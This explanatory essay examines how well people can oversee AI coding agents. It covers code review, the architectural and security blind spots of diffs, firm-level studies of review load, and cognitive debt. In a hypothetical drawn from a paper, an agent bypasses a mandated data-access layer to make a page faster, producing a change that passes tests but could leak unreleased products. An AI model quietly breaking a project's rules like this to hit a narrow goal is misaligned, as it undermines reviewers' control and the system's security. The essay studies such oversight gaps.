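# Human oversight of AI coding agents: keeping architecture and security visible to reviewers

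## Code review, software architecture and security exposure

Code review is the practice of having someone other than the author read a change to a program before the change takes effect. Most software companies and open-source projects do some form of it. The author used to be a colleague but is increasingly a coding agent, an AI model that carries out a task by repeatedly reading source code, editing files and running tools. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) cites estimates that 22% to 29% of active projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, showed traces of agent use by early 2026.

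Human oversight of AI coding agents relies heavily on reviewing diffs, which show line by line what a change adds and removes. A diff is good at showing whether the new lines make sense, but much worse at showing how they affect the system's structure or the ways an outsider could attack it.

### From task to merge

*Beyond the 'Diff'* (2026), a paper on supervising coding agents, gives a hypothetical example in which a developer tells an agent to "add a caching layer to speed up the product catalog" of a web application, such as an online shop. A cache keeps a copy of data that is slow to fetch, so the program can answer later requests from the copy.

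The agent searches the codebase for the code that produces the catalogue and edits that code. According to GitHub's troubleshooting guide, its agent, Copilot, does this in a temporary environment where it can run automated tests and linters before submitting its changes. An automated test runs part of the program and compares the result with the expected one. A linter checks code against fixed rules without running it. The agent then opens a pull request containing a description and the diff. A pull request is a proposed change submitted for review before it joins the shared codebase.

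GitHub's default settings involve a person at two points after that. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, the project's automated workflows (such as scripts that build and test the program) do not run on Copilot's changes until someone presses a button, because they can have access to passwords and other secrets. If the project requires approvals, the approval of the developer who asked for the work does not count towards the required number. Somebody else has to read the diff, request any corrections from the agent, and approve the change before anyone can merge it into the shared codebase.

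*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that in public GitHub projects, the developer who invoked the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of agent-written pull requests. The comparable figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5%. The share of merged agent pull requests that no human reviewed fell from over half in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the usual rate for human work. Whether agent work gets independent review more or less often than human work depends on whether the developer who wrote the prompt counts as a reviewer or as the author.

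The second approver may now be an AI tool instead of a person. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (September 2026) announced that Copilot's reviewing tool can submit approvals that count towards the required number. The feature is off by default, and administrators can limit it to chosen file paths.

### What review is for

Programmers mostly answer that review is for finding defects. Bacchelli and Bird, in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, surveyed 873 programmers and 165 managers at Microsoft in the early 2010s, and 44% of each group put it first. The two researchers then sorted 570 comments from real reviews. Only 78 of them, or 14%, concerned defects, and 65 of those dealt with slips of logic such as a wrong condition. Six raised a high-level problem and five raised security. So even among professionals reviewing each other's work,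 about one comment in fifty touched on design errors or exposure to attack. (Comments are an imperfect measure. A reviewer who checks the design and finds nothing wrong leaves no trace.)

Some firms treat enforcing the design as a separate job and give it to a separate person. The code review chapter of *Software Engineering at Google* describes three approvals that every change at Google needs. An engineer confirms that the code does what its author claims and that others can understand it. An owner of that part of the codebase confirms that the change belongs there. Someone with certified skill in the programming language confirms that the code follows the language's conventions. One person often gives all three approvals, but the owner's role, unlike the first engineer's, is to consider whether the code will be hard to maintain and whether the team has the expertise to look after it.

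Review also spreads knowledge of the system. Google cares more about whether a change is understandable than whether it is correct, and considers knowledge sharing one of the most underrated benefits of review. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, calls the way this used to happen a happy accident. Senior engineers could read code faster than junior engineers could write it, so reviewers never fell far behind, and the team learned how the system fitted together by reading each other's diffs.

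Code review also helps establish who is responsible for a change. An approval puts a second name on the change, and Google keeps the review as a historical record that any engineer can look up later. Agarwal and colleagues quote a practitioner who said, "When no human has deeply reviewed the logic, nobody owns it."

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can now serve every goal of review at lower cost, and that requiring human approval of agent output is unsustainable because the queue grows with every gain in coding speed. The argument is persuasive for defects and style. For knowledge transfer, the paper proposes that agents write explanations and architectural summaries when a change merges. These could well be better documentation than a busy colleague's remarks, although somebody still has to read them. But the paper works from four goals that it credits to Bacchelli and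 Bird (defects, standards, knowledge transfer and team awareness) and omits shared ownership of the code, which their survey also covered. Replacing the human reviewer leaves open who is accountable for the result. Some evidence also suggests that human and AI reviewers currently do different work. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), AI reviewers concentrated on defects and code improvements, while human reviewers more often asked what a change was meant to do and pointed to existing code elsewhere in the project.

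### Architecture and exposure to attack

A program's architecture is its parts, how they depend on each other, and the rules for those dependencies. In the online shop, the code that handles browser requests might call the code that handles orders, and only the order code might be allowed to call the code that accesses the database. A file usually declares that it uses another part of the program with an import, a line near the top of the file.

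An invariant is a property that must hold everywhere in a system. Ghimire and Damian give the example that only files in one database folder may import the database library. Other invariants concern behaviour. The instructions for coding agents in the Rust project's repository include one for a tool that analyses code while a programmer edits it: typing inside a function body must never invalidate data derived from the whole program.

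A system's attack surface is the set of points on its boundary where an attacker can try to get in, cause an effect or take data out, according to the *attack surface* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency. A new photo upload form adds a point. A trust boundary separates areas that deserve different levels of trust, such as the public internet and a company's private network. Requests that cross a trust boundary often need a check on who is asking and what they may do, and Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* adds that the data itself may need validation. For example, an online shop's server should check any price sent by a customer's browser before accepting it.

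A threat model is a written account of what an attacker could want, how they could get in and what stops them. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* reduces the exercise to four questions: what is the team building, how could it fail or be attacked, what will the team do to prevent that, and was the work thorough enough? For example, the shop's threat model might state that a customer could change the order number in a web address to see a stranger's order, and that the server prevents this by checking who owns the order. According to *Threat modeling in practice*, a guide from the software security foundation OWASP, teams commonly draw data flow diagrams to show what they are building. A diff includes neither the diagram nor the list of threats.

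### What a diff leaves out

A diff shows the lines that differ between two versions of a text, usually with a few unchanged lines around them. Architecture is largely about how the changed file relates to files that did not change, which the diff does not show.

*ARCHITECTURE.md*, a 2021 essay by the programmer Aleksey Kladov, points out that important invariants often consist of the absence of something. In a well-structured web application, for example, the code that represents the data does not depend on the code that draws the pages. No line of code states this rule, so a newcomer could read every file without learning it.

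*ContextCov* (2026) gives an example from the VS Code codebase. An agent adding a small function that tidies up file paths might put it in the same folder as the code that needs it, but VS Code's layering requires such general-purpose functions to be in a foundation folder. Both the function and its location would look reasonable to a reviewer reading the diff.

Reviewers can also overlook a missing security check, because there is no line of code to flag. *Context Before Code* (2026), an experience report on building two systems largely by prompting, found that vague prompts often produced code that was locally correct but structurally incomplete. The developers had to manually audit access control and tenant isolation, which keeps each customer organisation's data separate from the others'.

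Reviewers had trouble with unfamiliar code before coding agents existed. In Bacchelli and Bird's survey, 91% of programmers said that unfamiliar files take longer to review, and one explained that even a small change may require reading far more code than the change itself. Reviewers coped partly by talking to the author in person, which they did between 20% and 40% of the time. A reviewer can question an agent too, but an agent starts each session with no memory of the project, so it may never have had the background that a colleague would supply.

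In the scenario from *Beyond the 'Diff'*, the application's specification requires all database access to go through a data-access layer, a part of the program set aside for that purpose. The agent adds a cache to the controller, which is the code that receives a request and returns the answer. To fill the cache, the agent writes a database query directly into the controller, bypassing the layer. The code compiles and passes the existing tests, and the page is faster. The diff shows a new import and a query.

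The reviewer doesn't know that controllers in this system may not query the database. The diff doesn't show this rule and no test checks it. It is in the architectural specification, which the reviewer would have to know about and remember to consult during the review. The agent's reason for the shortcut, lower latency, is in the trace (the record of its reasoning and tool calls), which the paper's proposed monitoring framework would search for it.

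*Beyond the 'Diff'* treats the damage as structural, a small misalignment that compounds as agents add more. The damage could equally affect security. If the data-access layer also filters out products the shop has not yet released, the new query skips that filter, and the cache then serves the unfiltered result to every visitor.

Many projects have no specification to consult. The rule may be written in a context file, which contains plain-text instructions that an agent loads at the start of a session (CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, for example), or it may be known only to a few developers. Ghimire and Damian searched the context files of 3,346 open-source projects and could extract only 184 dependency rules precise enough for a program to check, from 115 projects. Of those rules, 33 (18%) did not hold on the day developers wrote them, mostly because older code already broke them. One rule banned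 a library from business code that imported it in 107 places. Even a careful reviewer who searched that codebase for precedent would find many examples that seemed to justify approving another violation.

It is less clear how often agents do this. The caching case is hypothetical, and nobody has measured how many reviewers would approve it. Ghimire and Damian confirmed violations in only 14 of the 7,480 commits (saved sets of edits) that could have broken one of the written import rules. The rate was 0.29% for commits with a trace of agent help and 0.16% for the rest, but 14 cases are too few to establish a difference. Breaches of these rules therefore look rare, but the count can't cover unwritten rules, which reviewers are least likely to know.

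### Time, knowledge and sight

A reviewer can miss the catalogue problem for quite different reasons, which complaints about "reviewing AI code" tend to run together.

Reviewers may have too many pull requests to check each one carefully. The architect who wrote the database rule would spot the query that breaks it in a minute, but may have forty other pull requests waiting and spend only ten seconds on this one.

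Reviewers need to understand a system to judge changes to it. A developer who joined last week could spend all afternoon on a diff and still not know enough to object to it. Long-serving developers can end up in a similar position through cognitive debt, the growing gap between how a system works and what its team understands of it.

Architectural visibility is a reviewer's ability to see how a change affects a system's parts, dependencies and rules. For example, a change might span sixty files and put a database query inside a helper function that a controller calls. An architect who knows the relevant rule and has a free afternoon for the review could still miss the problem, because nothing shows that the controller now reaches the database by a new route.

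Agarwal and colleagues make similar distinctions in a theory built from 3,100 blog posts and forum threads. They treat reviewers' workload, their comprehension of the code and the lost intent behind agent-written changes as separate factors, each with its own effects. The remedies also differ. A second architect would shorten the queue, but the newcomer would still not know the rule, and reviewers would still not see the new route to the database in a sixty-file diff.

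## What happened to code review at firms that adopted agents

A shortage of reviewers' time is the easiest of these problems to measure, because GitHub and similar services record when a developer opened each pull request, who commented on it and who approved it. Researchers have used these records to study what changed after firms adopted agents. On average, across several hundred firms, review became slower and each pull request drew more comments. But at one company that set out to double its output, the share of pull requests that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%.

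### Separating the effect of agents from everything else

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records from Jellyfish, a company whose software shows managers what their engineering teams are doing. The records start in January 2021 and cover coding activity on GitHub, tasks in Jira (a program for assigning and tracking work), calendars and the use of AI tools.

Chen and Stratton, economists at Harvard, used a staggered difference-in-differences design, which compares firms that adopted agents early with firms that adopted later or not at all. Comparing each firm only before and after adoption could not separate the effect of agents from the effects of hiring, layoffs and product changes over the same years.

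Suppose a firm adopts agents in March, and its pull requests rise from 100 a month to 140 by August. Over the same months, pull requests at firms without agents rise from 100 to 110. The method subtracts this rise of 10 from the adopting firm's 40 and attributes the remaining 30 to agents. "Staggered" means firms adopt at different times, so a firm that adopts in September can serve as a comparison for the March firm until then.

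The method assumes that without agents both groups would have followed similar paths. Chen and Stratton argue that this is plausible because buying software involves security checks, legal approval and small trials, which take much longer at some firms than at others for reasons unrelated to growth. Their argument is reasonable for output but less reassuring for review, because a firm might rewrite its approval rules in the month it buys agents. The estimated effect of agents would then include the effect of the new rules.

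### Slower reviews and more comments

Chen and Stratton have revised the paper as more data came in. The August 2026 version covers 718 firms and about 300 million work events, such as code edits, Jira tasks and meetings. The 14 November version covers 655 firms and 445 million events, according to *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026), a newsletter essay that summarises it. The November figures in the table come from Woodruff. The August figures come from the paper itself, except those for review time and comments, which come from *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (Pipeline Mag, 2026), an AI-written article.

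| Change after firms adopted agents | August version (data to March 2026) | November version (data to August 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved Jira issues | No significant rise | +13.7%, borderline significant |
| Review time | +49% | +56.1%, from submission to approval |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |

The two versions cover different sets of firms as well as different months, so the gap between the columns is not a trend.

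In August, Chen and Stratton could rule out a rise of more than 12% in resolved Jira issues, which usually mean that a piece of work has gone live. They also found no sign that issues had become bigger, which could have hidden a gain. The November estimate is above 12%. Agents may therefore be giving firms more software as well as more code, although finished work still grew less than a third as much as lines of code.

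In the November version, pull requests waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, and reviews took 58.5% longer. Chen and Stratton estimate that the labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% and that spent on review rose by 43.4%. By then 79.1% of the firms had AI review tools, but people still did most of the reviewing.

Bug reports per developer did not change significantly. Woodruff had written two days before that most teams respond to large amounts of AI code by approving it without much scrutiny, but withdrew the claim after reading the paper. Woodruff now thinks the delay shows that reviewers are catching problems and sending code back. The flat bug count is consistent with that, but it would also be flat if the extra code had been no buggier to begin with.

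### More volume, weaker drafts or stricter rules

Developers using agents may submit more pull requests than reviewers can handle. The pull requests may also need more fixes than before, or firms may have tightened their approval rules when they adopted agents.

Volume clearly rose, which is a good explanation for the longer wait for a reviewer. It does not explain why each pull request drew more comments, since hurried reviewers would probably write fewer. Reviewers also did not have much more to read in each pull request. In the November figures, lines of code grew only slightly faster than pull requests. The August version showed no significant change in the size of pull requests, according to Pipeline Mag.

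The best evidence that drafts got weaker is that reviewers asked for changes more often. Pipeline Mag reports that in the August version, the share of pull requests with a change request rose by about 12 percentage points from a baseline of 13%. At that baseline, a firm that handled 100 pull requests a month would have sent back 13. With 23% more pull requests and a quarter of them sent back, it would now handle 123 and send back about 31, so the number that passed without a change request would rise only from 87 to 92. This is a rough calculation from averages across firms, but it shows how firms can produce much more code while finishing only slightly more work.

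The extra comments are weaker evidence because AI tools also write review comments, 23.3% of them by March 2026 in the August version's data. If the 35% rise includes those, people may have written barely more comments per pull request than before. AI reviewers can also create work for people. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that after projects adopted GitHub Copilot's reviewer, their maintainers dealt with about 14% more comments per pull request and 10% more pull requests.

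The case for stricter rules as an explanation comes from a junior engineer, who told Chen and Stratton in an interview that AI-generated commits had caused outages at the engineer's firm. The firm then required a senior engineer to approve all AI-generated code. Only one senior engineer could approve changes on the project, and they reviewed the junior engineer's work about once a week. A rule like this would lengthen the wait, and a stricter reviewer might request more changes even if the drafts were as good as before. The comparison between firms cannot remove this effect, because the rule is introduced along with the agents. But this is one account from 21 interviews, and even here the firm introduced the rule because of bad AI-generated code.

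Reviewers probably received both more drafts and weaker ones, because volume alone would not make them send back nearly twice the share of pull requests. Stricter rules could explain part of that increase, and comparing firms that introduced such rules with firms that did not would show how much. In Chen and Stratton's model, AI can change both the amount and the quality of code that reaches reviewers, but Pipeline Mag notes that the paper does not measure how much of the delay comes from each.

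More reviewers would help with volume, but they would still be sending back poor drafts, and they would be hard to find. According to Woodruff, the November version shows that people overwhelmingly review code they already know, so the number of people who understand each part of the system limits how much a firm can review.

### From commits to releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found a similar narrowing among more than 100,000 GitHub developers. The study matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week one year earlier. A same-year comparison would have been poor because many developers who appeared not to use AI were using it privately.

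Autocomplete tools raised the number of commits by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total rise to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%. The number of projects developers worked on rose by only 50%, and the number of releases by 30%.

Comparing 180% with 30% is slightly unfair because the 180% includes agents that work on their own. According to MIT Sloan, the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for these agents because they cannot release software. Without them, the comparison is 140% against 30%. For agents that work alongside a developer, pull requests rose by 65% and releases by 20%. These figures are more useful for judging review because pull requests come just before it.

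Demirer and colleagues explain the drop with a "weak-link" model, in which each stage of production combines the previous stage's output with human effort. Its key parameter is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. At zero, extra code is useless without a matching increase in human effort. They estimate the elasticity at 0.25, which is low.

To see what this implies, take a review stage where incoming code (C) and human effort (H) both start at 1 and have equal weight. The equal weights are only for illustration. An elasticity of 0.25 then gives

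output = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If the amount of code doubles and human effort stays the same, output rises by 21%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%.

These results are consistent with a review bottleneck but don't prove that review is the cause. Between the pull request and the release, people also test the program and decide whether to ship it. Some of the new software may not have been worth finishing. In four app marketplaces, the researchers found more new apps but no increase in total use. Their data also omit most software that companies build for internal use, which the Jellyfish records are better suited to cover.

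### A company that reviewed less

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a mid-sized software company that responded differently to the extra code. In June 2025 its chief technology officer asked engineers to double their productivity within a year using AI, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The company paid for AI coding tools and did not limit their use. It reached the target in April 2026, when about 90% of pull requests were labelled as AI-authored.

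The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests. The company filled most of the gap with AI review, which rose from about 19% of pull requests to about 84%. The share with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes this as AI review largely replacing human review, which slightly overstates the change, since people still reviewed about two thirds of pull requests.

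The human reviews that remained were less likely to include comments. The share of pull requests on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting.

Reverts fell slightly as a share of pull requests. The number of reverts per developer rose, but more slowly than the number of pull requests. In the two weeks after an AI-authored change merged, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository.

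This casts some doubt on the idea that slow, careful review maintains quality. Bug reports stayed flat at the Jellyfish firms as they put more effort into review, but reverts also stayed flat at this company, where people gave each change less attention. Perhaps reviewers had never caught many of the problems that lead to reverts, which would fit Bacchelli and Bird's finding that few review comments concern defects.

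But reverts are a poor measure of damage to a system's structure or security. In the online shop from *Beyond the 'Diff'*, the new catalogue page works and loads faster, so nobody has a reason to revert the change that made it query the database directly. A missing access check can sit in the code for years until someone exploits it. He et al. therefore treat the flat revert rate as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and say they cannot rule out other harms.

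The company's records also provide some evidence against the explanation that review is slow because AI drafts are weaker. The researchers compared AI-authored pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-authored ones took about 20% longer from first human review to merge and drew about 9% more human comments, but did not go through more rounds of revision. It seems more likely that reviewers were asking questions about code they found hard to follow than that authors were repairing bad drafts. The comparison is not conclusive, because the company decided which pull requests to label as AI-authored and may have used AI for safer changes.

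The overall figure for review time at this company is misleading on its own. At the peak in 2025, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests took at least 66 hours from first commit to merge, and that figure fell in 2026. For pull requests with a written human comment, the same measure rose from 63 hours before the surge to a peak of 114, and was still around 73 in 2026. The overall figure fell because fewer changes received written human comments.

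Other firms will have reasons to do the same. According to Woodruff, Chen and Stratton's November version includes a simulation in which software output grows 57.8% by 2031 if review continues at its current pace, and 341.4% if review speeds up as fast as coding. This five-year projection is very uncertain, but Woodruff expects managers to want the larger increase and worries that some will get faster approvals by letting more changes through automatically, which would look the same as better review on a dashboard.

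It is hard to say which response is more typical. Woodruff points out that firms that pay for engineering analytics may be more disciplined than most, and the company in the other study had a public target that rewarded merging. In *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, Awan (2026) examined 669 developers in 103 repositories and found that reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive after agents arrived. But the same thing happened among 228 developers in repositories without agent activity. A wider trend may therefore explain some of the decline in review at the company with the target, but its before-and-after figures cannot show how much.

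### What the records leave out

These studies all measure reviewers' actions, so they don't show how much the reviewers understood. An approval without a comment could follow an hour of careful reading or a glance at the title, and a review that lasts two days may include only ten minutes of reading.

Trends in review comments can depend on the unit, because comments per pull request can rise while comments per line fall if pull requests get longer. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) counted human comments per thousand lines of code in merged pull requests. By June 2026 the rate had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for pull requests that used AI, and to 46% for the others. Neither measure shows whether the reviewer noticed an architectural change, such as a controller starting to query the database.

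Records of which reviewers know the code may soon become less reliable. If a firm judges familiarity by who has changed a file before, a developer whose agent made those changes will count as familiar with the file, possibly without ever having read it.

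## How developers lose their understanding of a system that agents write

Before coding agents, developers learned a file by changing it, so a developer who had changed it many times usually understood it. With an agent, a developer can ask for a change, read the diff and approve it without working out how to make it. A team can therefore review every pull request and still gradually lose track of how its system works.

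### Programming as theory building

Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, argued that the main product of programming is the knowledge programmers build up as they work, and that the code and documentation are secondary. He called this knowledge a theory, a term he borrowed from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. People who have a theory can do something well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer with the theory of an online shop could explain which part of the business each piece of code deals with, why it is written that way, and how best to add a feature such as gift vouchers.

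Naur's main example is a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a machine can run. One group of programmers, group A, had written a compiler that worked very well, and another, group B, wanted to extend it to handle a slightly larger programming language. Group B had the full code, long written discussions of the design, and a contract that entitled it to advice from group A.

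Group A instantly saw that several of the major designs group B submitted ignored facilities that were already built into the compiler and discussed at length in its documentation. The designs instead used patches that would have destroyed the power and simplicity of the original structure. Group A suggested simple solutions that fitted the existing design. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without group A's help. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it useless.

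Much like group B, a coding agent has plenty of text to read but no experience of building the system. Group B's patches might well have produced a working compiler and passed every test. Group A caught them because its members had created the design and so understood it in the way an architectural reviewer needs to.

Naur thought that newcomers could acquire a theory only by working closely with people who already had it. In Naur's terms, a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if the program still runs. This becomes visible when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. Naur also claimed that rebuilding a theory from documentation alone is strictly impossible. That is probably too strong, since developers do take over abandoned systems and agents make useful changes to code they have never seen. But judging by Naur's compiler example, useful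 changes can still damage a design.

### How cognitive debt builds up

Storey (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Victoria, uses Naur's idea to explain cognitive debt, which consists of gaps in developers' understanding of their system. A team can have a lot of it even if an agent has written clean, readable code with little technical debt, the accumulated design shortcuts that make code harder to change later.

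Storey saw cognitive debt in a student team building a product for an entrepreneurship course. By week seven or eight, the team could no longer make simple changes without breaking something. The students blamed messy code, but none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together. Storey does not say how much of the code AI had written, so the example does not establish that AI caused the problem.

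Agents can add to cognitive debt in several ways. First, developers learn less when they don't write the code. For example, a developer who adds a cache to a shop's catalogue by hand has to find out where the product data comes from, and may discover along the way that all database queries go through one layer. If they ask an agent to make the page faster instead, they can skip that search.

Each reader also faces more code. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) cites a practitioner whose weekly commits grew from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000 after coding agents arrived. Agarwal and colleagues theorize that a heavier load makes reviews shallower, which leaves reviewers with a poorer mental model of the code and makes their next reviews worse.

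Finally, developers learn less from each other's diffs. A junior developer who asked a colleague about an odd line used to get the reason for it, and often some history of the system. If an agent wrote the line, the colleague may have to guess the reason. Naur's way for newcomers to learn a system, working alongside people who hold its theory, then stops working well, even if the team still discusses every pull request.

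Agarwal and colleagues also propose that cognitive debt can grow even while reviewers pay close attention. If automated tools check the individual lines and people concentrate on the purpose and overall design of a change, they may never learn how the code works in detail. The researchers drew this hypothesis from practitioners' accounts and have not tested it. If it is right, the recent fall in the share of agent pull requests that nobody reviews does not mean that developers' understanding has recovered.

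Some developers told Storey that the problem is just poor engineering, which clear specifications, rigorous reviews, thorough tests and good documentation would prevent. In a follow-up post, Storey (2026) agreed in principle, but argued that AI makes new structure so easy to produce that a system can change faster than a team can form a stable understanding of it. Both sides want much the same practices but differ on whether teams will keep them up under pressure. The company that set out to double its merged pull requests gives some reason to doubt that teams will, because its human reviewers commented less and less.

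### An experiment with students and a coding agent

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) measured comprehension directly. They recruited 59 computer science students at two US colleges and dropped five who failed attention checks, leaving 54. Each student had up to 50 minutes to build a website for a tic-tac-toe variant in which players place two symbols per turn on a 5×5 board.

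The researchers randomly assigned each student one of two AI tools, both based on GPT-4.1. One was an agent that edited the student's files directly, showed its edits as diffs that the student could accept or reject, and summarised what it had done. The other was a chatbot that could not see the student's code and gave only short, generic snippets, so students had to write the program or adapt the snippets themselves.

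The agent group finished sooner and met more of the requirements. Both groups then took an unannounced 12-question quiz about their own code. They could not look at the code during the quiz, except for snippets included in some of the questions.

| Type of question | Agent group | Chatbot group |
|---|---|---|
| Select the names that appear in your code | 70% | 79% |
| Pick which of two equivalent snippets is from your code | 59% | 96% |
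| Identify the purpose of a snippet | 63% | 86% |
| Predict what would happen if a snippet changed | 74% | 75% |

A simple average of the four rows gives 67% for the agent group and 84% for the chatbot group. The gap is widest in the second row, where students who had used the agent did little better at recognising their own code than guessing, which would score 50%.

The last row shows no loss. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that agent users still understood how the website behaved without knowing the code. The second explanation would be a problem for architectural review, because someone who knows only how the shop's catalogue page behaves would have no reason to notice that it now queries the database by a new route.

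The students then had 20 minutes to extend their own websites with a new way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button. This time everyone used the chatbot. Students who had built their site with the agent scored about 4 percentage points higher on average, a difference that was far from statistically significant (p = 0.71). The margin of error ran from 16 points lower to 24 points higher.

In the researchers' statistical model, the agent group gained about 18 points from starting with better code and lost about 20 from understanding it less. This breakdown is less certain than the overall result because the researchers randomly assigned the tools but could not randomly assign how well each student understood the code. Still, it plausibly explains why the agent group's early lead mostly disappeared. Ferris and Bonilla cite the experiment as one reason to supplement code review with other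 controls when people cannot inspect everything.

Students who reviewed the agent's edits file by file did better on the quiz than those who sometimes skipped review, but they still scored below the chatbot group's average. The seven who at least sometimes accepted edits one file at a time averaged 78%. The six who sometimes sent a new prompt without reviewing the last edits, which accepted them automatically, averaged 62%. These groups are tiny, and the students who reviewed each file also knew more about web programming beforehand. Balepur and colleagues call for tools that involve people more actively than asking them to accept or reject edits. The Vibe-GUIDE trial tested one such idea, a live map of the program beside the agent.

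With a coding agent, students who knew little about web programming produced websites as good as those of more knowledgeable students, but they understood their own sites less well. A reviewer therefore can't assume that whoever submits a good agent-written pull request can explain it.

The experiment was very different from professional code review. The participants were students who each built one small website in three files, using a model that is now well out of date. A newer agent might produce better code, but the students would still not have written it. A professional who has worked on a system for years would start with much more knowledge of it.

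### A trial on learning a new library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 52 developers, most of them junior, done for the AI company Anthropic. The developers had 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used before. Half had a chat assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

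The group that used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the group that coded by hand, according to Anthropic's summary. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 marks out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Participants knew a quiz was coming, but the researchers had also told them to work as fast as they could.

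The gap was largest for questions about debugging and smallest for questions about reading code. Developers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, which probably taught them how Trio code goes wrong. Reviewers need the same knowledge to notice when plausible code will fail.

Not everyone who used AI learned less. The researchers watched screen recordings and grouped the AI users by how they had used the assistant. Four people who had it write all the code averaged 39%. Seven who asked it only conceptual questions and solved their own errors averaged 65%. Three who asked for code and explanations together averaged 68%, and two who generated code and then asked follow-up questions to understand it averaged 86%.

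The 12 people in the three high-scoring groups averaged about 69%, slightly above those who coded by hand. This is the best evidence in either experiment that developers can use AI without learning less, but it is weak, because participants chose how to use the assistant and the more capable or curious ones may have chosen better ways. However, the chatbot group in the student experiment also used AI and did well on most questions. The loss of learning seems to depend on how much of the thinking people hand over to the AI.

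Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with agents than with the chat assistant in their trial, because people have to think about a problem before they can ask a chat assistant about it. Their trial measured how much people learned about Trio, a library that was new to them, whereas Balepur and colleagues measured how well people knew their own programs. Both kinds of knowledge are useful in a review, since a developer might know Trio thoroughly and still not know why a particular system uses it.

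### What working developers report

Surveys reach more experienced developers, but they record what people believe about their own understanding. In August and September 2026, Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who used coding agents (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). Of these, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agent-written code, and 56% said they inspected diffs when reviewing it.

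Half of respondents agreed that they sometimes approved agent-written code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Most found it very or extremely demanding to understand and review code they had not written (59%) and to keep track of changes across files, sessions or agents (58%). Many were aware of the trade-off, since 51% chose to work without an agent when they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill.

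Only 20% logged or audited the agent's actions, so a reviewer with questions about the design may have no record to consult. Even among developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action, such as accessing the internet or reading sensitive files, without looking at it closely.

Wu and colleagues' sample is not representative, because they recruited through social media, referrals and a paid survey site. Their checks for duplicates, bots and careless answers cut 583 submissions to 203, but may have excluded some real developers and kept some fake ones.

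A second survey, by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, covered 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe, of whom 325 finished it. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review and benefits from the impression that human reviewers are struggling. Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say...*, reports that only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, and that 47% said their organisations relied on coding agents to review the code those agents had written.

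In the same survey, 82% said developers still manually reviewed most or all AI-generated code before merging it. But 58% said they understood the intent of the code but not every detail, and only 18% said reviewers regularly had enough context to judge how a change would affect the architecture and how much damage it could do.

The 18% figure might have been low before agents too, since programmers at Microsoft found unfamiliar files slow to review in the early 2010s. Respondents may also misjudge themselves. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which experienced open-source developers believed AI had sped them up when it had made them 19% slower. People may judge their understanding better than their speed, since participants in the student experiment who said they understood their code better tended to score higher on the quiz.

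The surveys and experiments all point to a loss of understanding, but none tested professionals on a system they had maintained with agents for months. It is therefore unclear how large the loss is in ordinary work or whether it keeps growing.

### Nobody ever understood the whole codebase

Nobody has ever understood a large codebase completely. Developers have always relied on code they had never read, and firms have old code whose authors left long ago, so it may seem odd to worry that developers will lose track of how agent-written code works.

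But Naur attributed the theory to a team and never claimed that one person had to hold all of it. Naur criticised a study of one large commercial system for ignoring how design decisions were spread among the system's 500 programmers. Storey likewise describes a theory held in fragments by many people, possibly thousands. At the online shop, perhaps only two developers know why controllers may not query the database, which is enough if one of them reviews the change that breaks the rule.

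Cognitive debt becomes dangerous when nobody understands some part of the system. If an agent writes a shop's refund system and the developer who requested it never works out how it handles partial refunds, there is no expert to ask.

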